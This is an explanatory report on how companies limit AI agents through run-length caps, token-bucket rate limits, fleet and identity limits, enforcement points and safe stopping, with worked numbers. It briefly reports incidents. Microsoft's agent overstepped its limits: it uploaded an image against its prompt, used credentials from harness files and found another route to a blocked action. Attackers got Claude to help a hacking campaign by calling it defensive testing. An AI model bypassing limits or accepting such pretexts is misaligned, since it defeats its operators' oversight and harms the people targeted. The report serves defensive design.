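Suppose a company has W hours of work for its agents and stops every run after L hours, so it needs W/L runs. If an agent commits unwanted acts at a constant rate of r per hour, each run produces rL of them on average, and the total is rL × W/L = rW, which doesn't depend on L. With 100 hours of work and one unwanted act every 50 hours, the company should expect two unwanted acts, whether it uses ten runs of ten hours or 100 runs of one hour.

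The result changes if the rate rises during a run. Suppose the rate starts each run at zero and is a × t after t hours. A run of L hours then produces aL²/2 unwanted acts, and W/L runs produce aWL/2, so halving L halves the total. If a is 0.01, 100 hours of work produces five unwanted acts in ten-hour runs and 0.5 in one-hour runs.

Both cases follow from a more general rule that the total is W multiplied by the average rate over the first L hours of a run. A shorter limit therefore reduces harm only if it lowers that average. If the rate falls during a run, a shorter limit increases harm. For example, an agent might make most of its mistakes while getting to know a project, averaging 0.1 mistakes in the first hour and 0.01 in each later hour. In ten-hour runs, 100 hours of work would produce 1.9 mistakes on average. In one-hour runs it would produce ten, because the agent is always in its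 first hour.

Restarting has a similar effect even when the rate rises. Suppose every run spends its first s hours rereading files and working out what to do, which leaves L − s hours for new work. The company then needs W/(L − s) runs. If the rate of unwanted acts is r + a × t, the total is lowest when

L = s + √(s² + 2rs/a).

For a start-up time of six minutes, an initial rate of 0.02 per hour and a growth rate of 0.01, this gives about 44 minutes. Shorter runs cause more harm overall because the six-minute start-up has to be repeated more often.

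Some harms need an unbroken effort of at least m hours. A limit below m prevents them if later runs can't continue the work, but a longer limit may not help. For example, cutting a limit from ten hours to five doesn't prevent an attack that takes two. The developer therefore needs to know m for its own model and tools, which is why the tests at different token budgets matter.

#### Stops that bring a review or a fresh start

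A limit can also help when the rate of mistakes is constant, if each stop ends the effects of earlier mistakes. The email agent might misread the refund policy at any moment, and every reply about refunds after that will be wrong. Suppose the agent works for W hours in runs of L hours, misreadings occur at a constant rate r, and each one leads to d wrong replies an hour until the run ends. A misreading occurs halfway through the run on average, so it causes wrong replies for L/2 hours. If misreadings are rare, and a review or fresh start at the end of each run clears them, the total number of wrong replies is close to rdWL/2. With one misreading every 50 hours, ten wrong replies an hour and 100 hours of work, the agent misreads the policy about twice whatever the length of the runs, but eight-hour runs produce about 80 wrong replies and one-hour runs produce about ten.

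However, stopping a run ends the error only if it clears the misreading. If the agent's summary for its next run includes the mistaken policy, the error continues. If a review catches a misreading with probability c, and a missed one carries over to the next run, the error lasts for L/2 + L(1 − c)/c hours on average. That is 0.75L if reviewers catch 80% of misreadings and 1.5L if they catch 50%. Suppose the company halves its limit, so that reviewers have twice as many runs to check, and their catch rate drops from 80% to 50%. The average misreading then lasts as long as it did before.

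### Evidence on long runs

Most evidence about long runs concerns failures at the task rather than unwanted acts. An agent that fails may do nothing worse than return a wrong answer. But if the failure rate rises during a run, it is more plausible that the rate of unwanted acts rises too.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's failure rate rises as a task goes on. Ord originally proposed that the rate is constant, then concluded in 2026 that it systematically falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that time horizon data cannot support this conclusion, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never fails at half of its tasks, and fails at the other half at a constant rate with a half-life of one hour. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56% of three-hour tasks. The success rate drops more slowly as the tasks get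 longer, as it would if the failure rate fell during each task, but the failure rate is constant within every task.

Zhao therefore tested the same work at two lengths. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, received chains of simple calculations in which each calculation used the previous result. In the first experiment, the model attempted 100 chains eight times each at both lengths. It got the first 24 calculations right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain had 48 calculations. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 calculations fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 to 96.

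The failure rate also rose within the longer chains. Qwen3-8B got all 48 calculations right about 50 percentage points less often than it would have if it had been as reliable in the second half as in the first. This is direct evidence of the rise, which the time horizon curves could not provide. However, the models were fairly small and did the arithmetic in a single answer, without tools or any way to check the results.

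The choice of limit depends on why accuracy falls. In a later experiment, Zhao varied the length of the list of numbers in the prompt separately from the number of results the model had to produce. The longer list lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, while asking for more results lowered it by only 1.3. If the same is true of agents, the problem is the amount of material the model has to take into account. An agent's context usually fills with tool results as it works, so a limit on running time would help indirectly, by keeping the context short. A developer could get much of the same benefit by clearing old tool results and letting the run continue.

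OpenAI's account bears more directly on unwanted acts. The company found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. An agent that forgets a rule is more likely to break it, which is a reason to expect the rate of unwanted acts to rise during a run. But OpenAI also trained the model to remember better, and the resulting model stayed aligned through longer runs. The growth rate a in the formula therefore depends on the version of the model, and a limit that suits one version may be too strict for the next. OpenAI gives no figures from which a developer could calculate the growth rate.

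OpenAI's other warning, that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, is not by itself a reason to shorten runs. If those opportunities arise at a constant rate, 100 hours of work will contain the same number of them whether the company divides it into short runs or long ones. The case of the model that kept trying for an hour is stronger evidence for shorter runs, because the act seems to have needed sustained effort.

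A developer can estimate the rate from its own logs by counting the unwanted acts in each hour of a run and dividing by the total time agents spent in that hour. If agents spent a total of 1,000 hours in the first hour of their runs and committed five unwanted acts there, the rate is 0.005 per hour. If they spent 100 hours in the eighth hour and committed four, the rate there is 0.04. Long runs usually involve harder tasks, so the difference could come from the tasks rather than from a change within a run. Zhao's method of giving the agent the same work at two lengths avoids this problem.

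On present evidence, the safest reason for a limit is that a developer can review the agent at each stop, because this reason does not depend on a rising rate. In an interview for *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) about the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, engineering professor Daniel Alabi argued that a long task can create new risks as the agent gains capabilities along the way. Each such change should lead to a reassessment of which tools the agent may use and whether it should continue. On this view, a developer should also stop a run when something important changes, such as the agent gaining access to a new system, even if the run is well within its limit.

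### What short runs cost

The most obvious drawback of a limit is that it stops agents from finishing some work. The model whose access OpenAI paused had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and the company had designed it to work alone for very long periods. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, larger token budgets improved results on difficult mathematics and command-line tasks as well as on cyberattacks, so a low token limit would worsen results on all three.

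Limiting the length of a run reduces performance less where extra length brings little benefit. Some benchmarks in those tests improved only slightly with larger budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer runs made performance worse. A developer can plot its agent's success against the length of the run and set the limit near the point where the curve flattens. The trial has to allow runs well beyond that point, because a curve can also flatten when a timeout or a cap on turns cuts the agent off.

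Splitting a long task can save work if someone can check each part. An agent with a 27-hour time horizon succeeds half the time when it attempts a task of 27 human hours in one run. If a failure becomes apparent only at the end, the agent needs two attempts on average, or 54 hours' worth of work. Suppose instead that someone divides the task into 27 one-hour parts, checks each one, and has the agent redo any that are wrong. By Ord's formula, the agent gets each part right 97.5% of the time, so the whole task needs about 27.7 hours' worth of work, plus the time for the checks.

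This calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that a checker can recognise a wrong one, which isn't true of many long tasks. An agent that starts a new run partway through a repair needs to know which fixes have already failed and why. If the notes from the previous run leave out a failed fix, the agent may try it again. If they include everything, the new run begins with much of the long context that the restart might have cleared. The task also has to be split at a sensible point. The email agent can stop after any message, but an agent that stops halfway through changing the format of a customer database may leave it unusable.

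### A worked choice

Suppose the company with the email agent also wants an agent to repair faults in its billing software. Most repairs take a skilled engineer less than four hours, some take a full day, and a few take longer. In a trial, the agent works four times as fast as the engineers. The company doesn't yet know the agent's time horizon on this work, so it calculates the success rate for two values: METR's 27 hours and the 2.7 hours estimated above from OpenAI's research tasks.

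| Engineer's working time | Agent's running time | Success with a 27-hour time horizon | Success with a 2.7-hour time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 97% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 90% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 81% | 13% |
| 27 hours | 6¾ hours | 50% | 0.1% |

The company then estimates the harm. It expects the agent to run for 100 hours a month. In the trial, the agent misunderstood how part of the software worked about once every 50 hours, and then made ten wrong changes an hour until someone noticed. Each wrong change takes an engineer an hour to repair. A review at the end of each run takes ten minutes and, the company assumes, catches any misunderstanding. The number of wrong changes a month is rdWL/2, as before, or ten for every hour of L.

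| Limit | Wrong changes a month | Hours spent on repairs | Hours spent on reviews | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 | 5 | 33.3 | 38.3 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| 2 hours | 20 | 20 | 8.3 | 28.3 |
| 4 hours | 40 | 40 | 4.2 | 44.2 |

If a review takes v hours and each wrong change takes k hours to repair, the total is lowest at L = √(2v/(rdk)). Here L is 1.29 hours, or 77 minutes, and the total is 25.8 hours. Any limit between one and two hours gives a total within 10% of the minimum, so the company doesn't need precise estimates. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in those estimates. If misunderstandings were four times as common, the best limit would only halve, to 39 minutes.

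The choice between one and two hours depends on the success rates. A two-hour limit lets the agent attempt repairs that take an engineer a full day. With a 27-hour time horizon, the agent would complete 81% of those, which could easily justify the small extra cost. With a 2.7-hour time horizon, it would complete 13%, and engineers would have to redo the rest. The company starts with one hour and records how often the agent succeeds on repairs of each length. When a promising repair reaches the limit, the reviewer can allow another hour, so a repair that would take an engineer a day is reviewed once, halfway through. The company also limits the number of steps, based on what the agent did in an hour during the trial, because a faster model could otherwise do much more before its first review.

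An hour may still be too long to prevent a serious attack, as Kimi-K3's results in *RangeFactory* suggest. Suppose the company's own tests find that the agent could break into a neighbouring system in 40 minutes. A 20-minute limit would leave some margin, but it would require 300 reviews a month and raise the total to about 53 hours, and an attack could still continue over several runs. Repairing the billing software doesn't require access to other systems, so the company removes that access and keeps the one-hour limit to guard against ordinary mistakes.

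## Setting limits on call volume and parallel runs

An agent limited to one-hour runs can still make any number of calls in that hour, and any number of copies can run at once. A *rate limit* caps the number of calls in a given period, and a *fleet limit* caps the combined activity of all simultaneous runs. Developers need these limits because people take time to notice a mistake. The *detection delay* is the time between a harmful action and someone or something stopping the agent. A developer who knows this delay can calculate how many calls the agent could make before it is stopped.

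### The token bucket

The usual way to enforce a rate limit is the *token bucket*, an algorithm network engineers use to cap each sender's share of a connection. Its tokens are permits to make a call, not tokens of text. The bucket holds at most b permits. New ones arrive at a steady rate of r per minute and are discarded if the bucket is full. Each call uses one permit. If none is left, the harness refuses the call or holds it until the next permit arrives.

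Suppose the email agent has a bucket of 20 permits that refills at two per minute. It can make 20 calls in the first few seconds, but then has to wait half a minute for each further call, so its morning of 93 calls takes at least 36½ minutes. An empty bucket refills to ten permits after five idle minutes and to its maximum of 20 after ten.

In any window of T minutes, the agent can make at most b + rT calls. The bucket holds at most b permits when the window opens, at most rT more arrive before it closes, and each call uses one. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on computer networks, proves the same result for network traffic.

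Networks often require one permit per byte, so a large packet uses more of the allowance than a small one. If a developer likewise requires one permit per deleted job, the size of the bucket also limits how many jobs a single action can delete. A bucket that holds 20 permits would block a command to delete 200 jobs, like the one in Malhotra's cleanup accident, provided the harness counted the jobs before running the command.

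### Calls made before someone stops the agent

The agent can make at most b + rT calls between its first harmful action and the stop, where T is the detection delay. Suppose an employee needs 30 minutes to notice that the email agent is promising wrong refunds and to shut it down. With the limits above, the agent can make at most 20 + 2 × 30 = 80 calls in that time, compared with 900 if it had no limits and made a call every two seconds.

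*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, lists rate limits as a defence that "buys time for detection". To keep the number of calls within a tolerable maximum H, a developer can set the refill rate to at most (H − b)/T, so halving the detection delay T lets the developer double the rate. The table applies this formula to a maximum of 80 calls and a bucket of 20.

| Detection delay | Highest refill rate | Shortest time for the 93-call morning |
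|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 a minute | 6 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 6 a minute | 12 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 2 a minute | 37 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 a minute | 73 minutes |
| 14 hours (overnight) | about 4 an hour | 17 hours |

A company that wants a faster agent can therefore pay for better monitoring. It should base the limit on the longest monitoring delay of the day, because an agent limited to two calls a minute could make 1,700 calls during a 14-hour overnight delay. Faster monitoring doesn't prevent the first 20 calls, which the agent can make before anyone could react. If 20 harmful actions in a row would be unacceptable, the company needs a smaller bucket.

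GitHub prevents such bursts by enforcing a ten-second wait between assigning tasks to agents and a five-second wait between starting workflows. Developers cannot switch these waits off. One assignment every ten seconds still adds up to 360 an hour, so such short waits do little when nobody notices a problem for hours.

A lower rate helps less if people notice a problem only after it has happened many times. Suppose customers start to complain once the agent has sent 50 wrong replies, and the company then needs ten minutes to stop it. The agent can send at most b + 10r more in that time. With b = 20, the total is up to 90 wrong replies at two a minute and 80 at one a minute. Halving the rate prevents only ten replies, because the slower agent still sends the first 50 before anyone complains.

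### Parallel runs and fleet limits

If k runs each have their own bucket, together they can make up to k(b + rT) calls. With a 30-minute delay, running 100 copies of the email agent instead of one raises the maximum from 80 calls to 8,000.

According to the textbook chapter, the combined traffic needs all the senders' full burst allowances only when their bursts coincide. Agents that share a model and a task are more likely to act together than unrelated senders on a network. If the company publishes a new refund policy that the model misreads, all 100 copies could start making the same promise on the same morning. Mohammadi's simulated purchasing agents exceeded their company's loss limit in this way.

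A fleet limit makes all the runs share one bucket. With b = 300 and r = 10 per minute, the 100 agents can together make at most 300 + 10 × 30 = 600 calls in half an hour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a simple version, in which all the agents that use the same API key share a bucket. An API key is the credential that identifies a customer's software. This bucket counts the tokens that the model processes each minute.

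This protection can slow ordinary work a great deal. If each of the 100 agents needs 93 calls for its morning's work, the fleet needs 9,300 in total. These would take 15 hours under the shared bucket, compared with 37 minutes under the individual limits. But most of those calls only read or label messages. If the company applies the fleet limit only to sent replies, the agents need 1,200 permits and finish in about 90 minutes. The limit still ensures that no more than 600 replies can go out before someone stops the fleet.

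Each run should also keep its own limit. Otherwise a single faulty run could use all 300 permits within seconds and leave none for the other 99. The figure of 600 also depends on the employee stopping every run. If the employee stops only the run that caused the first complaint, the others can go on making the same mistake.

A developer can also limit k itself. By default, GitHub allows one agent job at a time for each AI engine. If a platform limits how quickly customers can start runs, the developer can calculate the maximum number of parallel runs. Any run active now must have started within the last L minutes, where L is the run-length limit. If each start uses a permit from a bucket that holds b permits and refills at r per minute, at most b + rL runs can be active at once. With a bucket of five permits, one new permit a minute and a one-hour run limit, the maximum is 65 runs.

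Anthropic's customer guide *Rate limits* gives a limit of 300 requests a minute for creating agents, sessions and their working environments on the company's hosted agent service. If a customer used all of these requests to start one-hour sessions, about 18,000 could be running at once. A limit on how often sessions start therefore does little to limit how many run in parallel, unless the limit is low or the sessions are short.

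### Totals, windows and refilling allowances

A token bucket limits sudden floods of calls well but allows slow harm to continue indefinitely. At two calls a minute, an agent can make up to 2,900 calls in its first day. A fixed total per run stops the agent after the same number of calls, however long it goes unwatched. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a study of attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, limited each run to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 2,100 seconds.

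A third option is a fixed window, such as 120 calls an hour, reset on the hour. This has the same average rate as two calls a minute, but freeCodeCamp points out that a fixed window can let through double the intended rate at its edges. An agent could make 120 calls at 9:59 and another 120 at 10:00. With a 30-minute detection delay, it could therefore make up to 240 calls, compared with 80 under the token bucket.

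| Limit | Most calls during a delay of T minutes | Harm it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total of M per run | M, however long the delay | Losses that add up, such as refunds, and work that nobody watches | A new run gets a new total |
| Fixed window of n calls an hour | 2n, for delays of up to an hour | Mistakes that people check for on a schedule | Double the quota around a reset |
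| Refilling allowance | b + rT | Sudden floods of messages or deletions | Slow harm that nobody notices |

A fixed window works better if the count resets after a review rather than when the window ends. If the email agent may promise ten refunds, and may promise another ten only after an employee has checked the first ten, there can never be more than ten unchecked promises.

Microsoft's *Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for developers of agents, recommends combining a fixed total, as a safety net, with a token bucket to control the pace. A developer can also use two buckets, a small one that refills quickly and a large one that refills slowly, and require a permit from both for each call. Suppose the email agent has its usual bucket of 20 and a second bucket of 150 that refills at six permits an hour. The 93-call morning takes no longer than before, but over a 14-hour night the second bucket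 reduces the maximum from 1,700 calls to 234.

When a developer combines several limits, one can make another redundant. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), which studies attacks that run up an agent's bill, tested three configurations, each limiting the calls per turn, the consecutive turns with tool calls, and the total calls. The strictest allowed two calls per turn, three consecutive turns, and ten calls in total, so an agent had to pause after six calls. The most relaxed allowed five calls per turn, ten consecutive turns, and 30 calls in total. An agent that made all five calls each turn would reach the total after six turns, so the limit on consecutive turns would have no effect.

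### Limits tied to an identity

If each run has its own bucket, every new run starts with a full one. With 20 permits and two more each minute, an agent can make 22 calls in a one-minute run. Thirty back-to-back runs could make 660 calls in half an hour, though the company expected no more than 80. To prevent this, the bucket has to belong to something that lasts longer than a run, such as an API key, a user or an organisation.

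A limit per key contains the damage from one faulty program or stolen credential, but a user may hold several keys. A limit per user covers all their keys, and a limit per organisation covers all its users. Anthropic enforces its limits on the whole organisation with a token bucket. A customer can divide its account into workspaces and set a lower limit for each, but the overall limit applies even if the workspace limits add up to more. The customer could give the email agents their own workspace with a lower limit, so that a fault there doesn't use up the other teams' allowance.

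Developers have to decide what counts toward a limit. By default, Anthropic's limits on input exclude text that the system has recently processed and stored. A customer with a limit of two million tokens a minute could process ten million if 80% of them were already stored. Long agent runs resend much of the same text at every step, so such a limit restricts them much less than it appears to.

A user can get around a per-account limit by using several accounts. If each account is allowed 80 calls per half hour, a user with 100 accounts can make 8,000 in that time. The limit therefore restricts such a user only to the extent that additional accounts are hard to get.

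In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. An account that starts with 20 permits and gains two a minute could make that many calls in less than six hours, so even a strict limit per account would have been a small obstacle. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed this traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

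Anthropic traced the campaigns by finding what the accounts had in common, including payment methods, internet addresses and synchronised activity. Once a developer has linked accounts this way, it can give them a single shared allowance. It can also make new accounts less useful to attackers. Anthropic may start new organisations below its standard limits and raise their limits automatically as they build up a history of use, partly, it says, to protect against fraud. A patient attacker can build up that history too, but has to do so for every account.

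Limits tied to identity should work better against accidents than against deliberate evasion. An email agent that has misread a refund policy has no reason to look for another account, and usually no way to open one. These limits can still fail to prevent harm when runs under different accounts combine their work.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. The AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. At the peak of the attack, it made thousands of requests, often several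 per second. Anthropic's November announcement originally gave the rate as thousands per second, but the company corrected this the next day.

People supervised the campaign at long intervals. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next stage. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the review that followed took five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that each campaign needed perhaps four to six important human decisions.

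The speed let a few operators pursue many targets at once. At two requests a second, 3,000 requests take 25 minutes. A limit with a bucket of 20 requests and a refill of two a minute would stretch that to about 25 hours from one account. But the attackers had more than one account, and the limit would also make Claude Code very slow for ordinary programmers.

Typical commercial limits are much looser. Anthropic's lowest standard tier in November 2026 allows 1,000 to 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model. That is about 17 to 67 a second, so an agent could make several requests a second without reaching the limit. Limits were tighter for at least some customers around the time of the campaign. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Rate limits* included a table that allowed 50 requests a minute for each model. Anthropic's description of the campaign doesn't give the limits on the attackers'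 accounts, so it is unclear whether any limit slowed the attackers.

Request volume also helped to expose the attack. The hackers had split their work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic writes that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. A strict rate limit might have slowed the campaign but also made it less conspicuous, so a developer should also look for suspicious patterns in low-volume use. High speed alone is weak evidence of an attack, since a team of legitimate coding agents can work just as fast.

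Anthropic then spent ten days establishing the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. In that time, an account it had not yet identified could make more than 28,000 requests at two a minute. During an investigation that long, a company can reduce the harm further by lowering the limits on suspect accounts before it is certain enough to ban them.

The problem persists. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

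### Order limits in finance

Stockbrokers face a similar problem, because a faulty trading program can send many orders before anyone intervenes. Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, makes brokers with direct access to an exchange check orders before they reach the market. The rule, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls that reject any order that would take a customer or the broker over a pre-set financial threshold. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size is unreasonable, either individually or over a short period.

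The threshold for each customer resembles a limit per organisation, and the broker's own threshold resembles a fleet limit. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that these checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps to carry out the order. The broker chooses the thresholds but should be able to justify them and show how they limit its losses. Only the broker may adjust these financial limits, so a customer can't raise its own.

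The trading firm Knight Capital had no effective overall limit in August 2012, when a software fault cost it more than $460 million. While processing 212 small customer orders, its software sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and completed over four million trades, according to the SEC. Knight later paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule, which was already in force at the time.

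The SEC (2013) found that Knight's controls could not block orders that exceeded the firm's overall threshold. The account that received the trades was not linked to the automated controls on the firm's total exposure. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, so these early warnings did not lead to a stop or shorten the detection delay.

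Knight also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving its software with the orders customers had placed. A developer could apply the same idea by allowing the email agent one reply for each message it receives. On a morning with 40 emails, the agent could send at most 40 replies, and the limit would rise on busier days. This would stop a runaway loop, but it would not prevent the agent from answering 12 billing questions incorrectly.

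Even with the rule in place, some brokers fail to add up activity across their systems. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, criticises firms whose separate controls miss excessive messages from one customer across different connections and trading venues. A company with agents could make the same mistake by giving its mail server, payment service and database separate limits. To enforce a fleet limit, it needs either one checkpoint that every consequential action passes through or a shared count that every checkpoint reads before allowing an action.

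## Enforcing a limit and stopping a run safely

A company can place such a checkpoint at four points between the model and whatever it changes. When the email agent requests a refund, the request goes from the model provider's interface to the harness. It may then pass through a *gateway*, a separate server that relays all of the company's tool calls, before reaching the payment service.

| Place | Who controls it | Information available there | Could the agent alter it? |
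|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's interface | The model's developer | Text, tokens and proposed tool calls, for every customer | No |
| Harness | Usually the customer | Each step and its result, for one run | Yes, if the agent's code runs on the same machine |
| Gateway | The customer's security staff | The destination and content of each request, for all the company's agents | Not if it runs on a separate machine |
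| System acted upon | Whoever runs the payment service or database | The records affected, and requests from people and other software | Only with administrator permissions |

A company would count tokens at the provider, steps in the harness, and refunds at the gateway or the payment service, because no single place has all the information. The provider can count tokens but can't tell whether a refund went through. The payment service has the day's total of refunds but no record of the instruction that led to each one.

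A model may follow a prompt instruction such as "make no more than ten refunds", but the instruction can't prevent an eleventh refund if the model doesn't follow it. Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft give an example in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). Their product, Azure SRE Agent, investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. The agent once had to interpret a test screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The network didn't block the upload, even though the prompt prohibited it.

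A limit in the harness can also fail if the agent can access the harness. In an early test, Microsoft ran the harness on the same machine as the code the agent wrote. When the agent's credential expired, it used what it found in the harness's files to obtain a new one, although the harness was supposed to issue credentials. An agent with that much access might also be able to change a step counter.

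Microsoft now runs the agent's code in a separate virtual machine, blocks outgoing connections by default and keeps the credentials at a gateway. For each tool call, the agent's machine gets a single-use handle for one operation at one destination, and the gateway exchanges it for a real credential. Every call that needs a credential passes through the gateway, so a company could also count those calls there. The controls have to cover every route. Microsoft found that its agent could still carry out a blocked action through a different channel, and it has since closed that gap.

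### What providers leave to the customer

*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 survey of controls on models in use, compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock offered, using documentation from May 2026. All four enforced rate limits, returned an error when a customer exceeded them, and let customers define the form a tool call must take. According to the survey, only OpenAI offered its own isolated environment for an agent's tools. Anthropic defined tools for running commands and editing files but left the customer to provide a safe machine to run them on.

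The providers' emergency controls are coarse. They can slow, suspend or end a customer's access, or retire a whole model. A company that wants to stop one faulty run while 99 others continue needs its own stop control in the harness or at the gateway.

The survey classifies all these controls as deployable today, but only in the sense that a commercial product exists. It found none of the 20 mechanisms it covers adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself.

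Some settings record a limit without enforcing it. In the policy files of Microsoft's toolkit for agents, for example, a developer can set the maximum number of tool calls to three. The toolkit only stores this number, so the developer's own application has to count the calls and stop the agent. A developer can check whether a limit is enforced by giving a test agent a task that needs more calls than the limit allows.

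### Advisory budgets and hard ceilings

An *advisory budget* is a limit the model knows about and tries to keep to, while a *hard ceiling* cuts the model off whether or not it has finished. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide for developers, describes an advisory budget for a whole run. The developer chooses a number of tokens, and Claude receives a countdown as it works so it can finish tidily before the tokens run out.

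Anthropic calls a run's token budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Claude may exceed it when stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm than finishing. The enforced ceiling is a separate setting that applies to each request, and a run can contain many requests. In Anthropic's sample code, the budget is 64,000 tokens for the run and the ceiling is 128,000 tokens for each request. A run of 50 requests could therefore produce up to 6.4 million tokens, 100 times its budget, without exceeding the ceiling. A developer who wants a firm limit on the whole run has to program the harness to add up the tokens and stop the run when it reaches that limit.

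The harness's token count can also differ from the model's countdown. The countdown includes Claude's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answers, and counts each token once. The harness usually resends the whole conversation with every request, so adding up the tokens sent would give a much higher total. If the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, the countdown restarts from the full budget unless the harness passes on the amount remaining. Only the model receives the countdown, so the developer can't read it to check.

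Little evidence has been published on how agents behave when they know their budget, beyond the overruns in *To Call or Not to Call*. A running countdown may work better than a number stated once, but Anthropic gives no figures for how often Claude overruns. It warns that Claude may refuse a task, attempt a much smaller version or stop early if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming. Anthropic advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget, then start with a budget large enough for 99% of those tasks.

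Claude also reasons less as the budget runs down. This saves tokens, but an agent may give the least thought to whatever it does last. Developers should therefore avoid leaving the riskiest step of a task until the budget is nearly gone.

Advisory budgets and hard ceilings work best together. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown*, part of the manual for a program that manages coding agents, describes one way to combine them. The program gives an agent one final turn to save its work and write a summary when 20% of the budget remains or the agent reaches its step limit.

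### What to do with unfinished work

The simplest way to enforce a hard ceiling is for the harness to refuse further calls once the agent reaches it. This suits the email agent, which can stop after any message and leave the rest to an employee. The harness should tell the agent why it refused, since an agent that receives only an error may try again or look for a workaround.

Another option is to let the agent read but not write. It can then finish investigating a fault and report what it found, without repairing anything. The harness has to block outgoing messages as well as changes, or the agent could still leak what it reads.

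The harness can also ask a person whether to continue, but people approve most requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents. In a separate study, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, these results favour asking rarely, and asking about the rest of the plan instead of the next command.

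If nobody is available to answer during an overnight run, the harness can save the agent's work and hand it over in the morning. A useful handover note lists the finished work, any change still in progress, and the attempts that failed. The agent needs some of its allowance to write the note, so the warning has to come before it reaches the limit.

Finally, the harness can undo the work. Microsoft's *Execution Sandboxing*, a tutorial for developers, covers *sagas*, sequences in which each step has a matching step that reverses or compensates for it. A saga could cancel a refund that the payment service hasn't yet sent, but it can't recall an email. Undoing work also takes calls. A limit that blocks every call would block these too, so the harness should keep a separate allowance for them.

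### A database migration cut off halfway

Suppose a company's billing database stores in pounds what each of 40,000 customers owes, and an agent has to convert the amounts to pence, a kind of change called a migration. The obvious method is to multiply every amount by 100 in place. If a limit stops the agent halfway, 20,000 amounts are in pence and the rest are still in pounds. The billing software still treats every amount as pounds, so a customer whose £25 has already been converted to 2,500 pence gets a bill for £2,500.

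None of the responses above works well at this point. Refusing further calls or switching the agent to read-only leaves the wrong amounts in place. Restarting from the beginning would multiply the converted amounts again. Undoing the change requires a record of which amounts the agent had converted, because 2,500 could be £25 already converted to pence or £2,500 still in pounds.

The company can avoid this by designing a migration that can stop safely. The company adds a second column for pence, keeps the original, and changes the software to write every new amount to both. The agent then fills in the existing amounts in batches of 1,000. Each batch is a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database either completes in full or cancels. After the last batch, the agent switches the billing software to the new column and checks some bills.

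| Point at which the run stops | State of the billing system | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| During a batch | The database cancels that batch, and bills still use pounds | A later run repeats the batch |
| Between batches | Bills still use pounds | A later run continues from the last finished batch |
| After the switch but before the checks | Bills use pence amounts that nobody has checked | The harness switches back to pounds |
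| After the checks | Bills use the checked pence amounts | A person decides when to delete the old column |

The agent uses one call to copy each batch and another to check it, so the 40 batches take 80 calls. The switch takes one call, the final checks take ten, and switching back would take one more. The harness should therefore allow the switch only if at least 12 calls remain. With a limit of 90, the agent has ten calls left after copying, so the harness stops it before the switch and hands over the task. The bills are still correct, and a later run can make the switch.

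The harness has to decide this before the switch, because a counter that stops the agent at call 90 would interrupt the checks. The harness should also switch back itself, using a script the company has tested, so that the repair doesn't depend on an agent that has run out of calls.

### Stopping when something looks wrong

A run can go wrong long before it reaches a limit on calls or time. Auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, responds when a model repeatedly attempts actions that a second model has blocked. It launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). By November, Anthropic had made it the default for interactive programming sessions.

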